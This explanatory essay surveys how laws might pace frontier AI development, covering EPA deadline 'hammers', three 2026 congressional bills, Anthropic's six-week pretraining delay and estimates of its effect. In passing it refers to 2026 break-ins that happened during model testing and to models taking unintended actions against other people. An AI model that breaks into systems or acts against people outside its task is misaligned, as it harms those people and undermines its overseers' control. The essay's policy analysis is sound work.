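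The export controls that the Trump administration briefly imposed on Anthropic's models are the closest AI example, and a less encouraging one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but wants a defined procedure that would rule out "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He has an obvious interest, but officials who must give reasons and allow appeals are less likely to reverse themselves within weeks.

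### Making delay expensive

Agencies often miss the deadlines that legislators set. In 1976 Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write rules on hazardous waste, but the agency issued the main ones in 1980 and its standards for landfills in 1982. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a Washington nonprofit, found that the EPA had met 14% of the deadlines in its statutes.

In its 1984 hazardous waste law, Congress divided hundreds of wastes into batches and gave the EPA a deadline for setting treatment standards for each batch. If the agency had not set standards for a waste by the final deadline, nobody could put that waste in a landfill. Lawyers call such a default a "hammer". Waste companies might otherwise have welcomed delay, but the hammer meant they needed the EPA to finish.

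It mostly worked. The EPA issued the standards for solvents and dioxins on time in November 1986 and completed the last batch in May 1990, just before the strictest default would have applied. It missed the deadlines for some wastes in between, and a milder default took effect for those. The rush also caused problems, as a court threw out parts of the last batch in 1992 and the agency had to redo them. An agency under this kind of pressure may also neglect other work that has no default attached.

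The EU created nearly the opposite incentive for high-risk AI. When the technical standards were late, legislators postponed companies' duties, so a company that disliked the rules had no reason to want the standards finished. Under a hammer, companies without a standard to follow might have had to stop selling their products. That would have been harsh on small firms, which had no control over the standards committees, and legislators might well have postponed the deadline anyway.

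### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
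| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Status | Discussion draft | Announced on 3 December | Revised version of a July bill |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Who can block a model | Commerce secretary | Government, whose approval each advanced model needs before release | Government |
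| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Release depends on approval | No |

SAFE also covers models that a company uses only internally. That would help with cases like the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing and may fall outside the EU's AI Act. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

Supporters think independent testers will adapt faster than government staff. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," said Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes a market in independent verifiers, when he endorsed the July version of FRONTIER (Capitol Releases). But a company that can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one, as steamboat owners did under the 1838 boiler law. In comments on a different blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier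 AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier companies, so government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the agency behind it. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), an earlier House draft would have given the federal testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times what Congress allowed its forerunner in 2024.

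The legal researcher Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the same House draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its three-year override of state laws made it harmful overall. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". Leaving stronger state laws in place makes the bills better for the states but probably harder to pass, because many Republicans mainly wanted a single national standard in return for accepting regulation.

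SAFE's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Over 18 months, a measure of capability that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before most of the bill's duties would apply.

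Some of the wait is hard to avoid because the regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could cover part of it with a default rule, such as requiring each company to follow its own published safety framework from the day the bill becomes law.

Members of Congress can draft bills quickly. FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* noted with surprise. But none of the three bills has passed either house.

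### Time for defenders to prepare

Laws may not need to adapt as quickly if people have more time to prepare for new AI capabilities. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, developed one version of this idea in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that governments cannot limit a dangerous capability to a few developers for long. The first company to reach it may spend a fortune, but better chips and methods soon make it cheap enough for many others. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Society can use this time to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software or requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

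The buffer may be short. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models running on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A hospital that needs six months to replace an insecure system could do so in that time, but a government that needs three years to pass a screening law could not.

Slowing the leading company does not necessarily lengthen the buffer. Suppose the leader reaches a capability in January and free copies are available in October, a buffer of nine months. If the leader waits six weeks and the others don't, the copies still arrive in October and the buffer shrinks to seven and a half months. If the others depend on imitating the leader, the copies also arrive six weeks later, so the buffer is still nine months, but people have six more weeks before it begins. A company could lengthen the buffer by building the model on schedule, protecting it from theft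 and giving defenders access first.

Defenders also need the capacity to use their head start. Small software projects such as curl already struggle to keep up with the real flaws that AI finds.

### A six-week delay worth two or three days

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to advance capabilities slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident had prompted the delay.

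Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, since Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead, while the AI Futures Project compares it with the time until AI becomes dangerous.

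The estimate is so low because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, and the run can use those improvements when it starts. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay. His group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has no reason to make a short one look effective, but its reasoning is sound.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that this shorter wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays add up because each model helps to build the next.

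For legislation, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for a wait of that length are about two months and three and a half to five months. These generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and he stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

A voluntary delay also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar objection to the proposals in Amodei's September essay, which compared outside evaluators at Anthropic with bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Karpf adds that Amodei did not postpone Anthropic's stock-market listing, despite being worried enough to write the essay.

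### Putting a speed limit into law

SAFE would let the federal testing centre hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what goes into developing a model. The centre could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce because METR's time horizons are already unreliable for the best models. If a regulator limited growth to a doubling every year, a company could argue for months about whether its model had broken the limit. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on computing power for AI research. These are easier to check, but they would not cover progress from better methods.

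Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. Precursors come before superintelligence, so a useful definition of them will always be close to what companies already sell. Legislators therefore risk either banning useful products or drawing the line so late that the ban has no purpose. According to Reason, Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

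### What slowing down would cost

Amodei wants AI development to go slower but rejects a full pause. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would postpone great benefits. In his September essay, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

How much the lost benefits of a delay matter depends on how much danger the delay removes. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year once it arrived. A six-month delay would then lead to 500,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. If the delay also lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as the reduction was more than one in 16,000. People who think such a disaster is a serious possibility will find a reduction of that size easy to believe, while people who think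 it is science fiction will count only the 500,000 deaths. Neither the number of lives AI would save nor the reduction in risk comes from data, so the calculation mostly shows where people disagree.

A more practical problem is that rivals may not slow down. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A law could bind every American company but not Chinese ones, and Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, too long for the United States to slow down alone with so short a lead. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as competition allowed. His plan depends on each country being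 able to check the other's AI research, which is easier to hide than a missile silo.

Institutions might also waste the time a delay gives them, as Colorado did after postponing its AI law. Biologists used their time much better when they held back on recombinant DNA in 1974. They stopped specific experiments until a specific question about containment was answered, and a body that could write the rules already existed.

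Congress could copy that arrangement by setting a speed limit on AI development that applies until the regulator completes a required task. For example, until the regulator had a working test for dangerous capabilities, AI companies might have to wait 90 days before using each new model for research. The companies would then have a strong reason to help the regulator finish the test, but also a reason to press it to accept a weak one.
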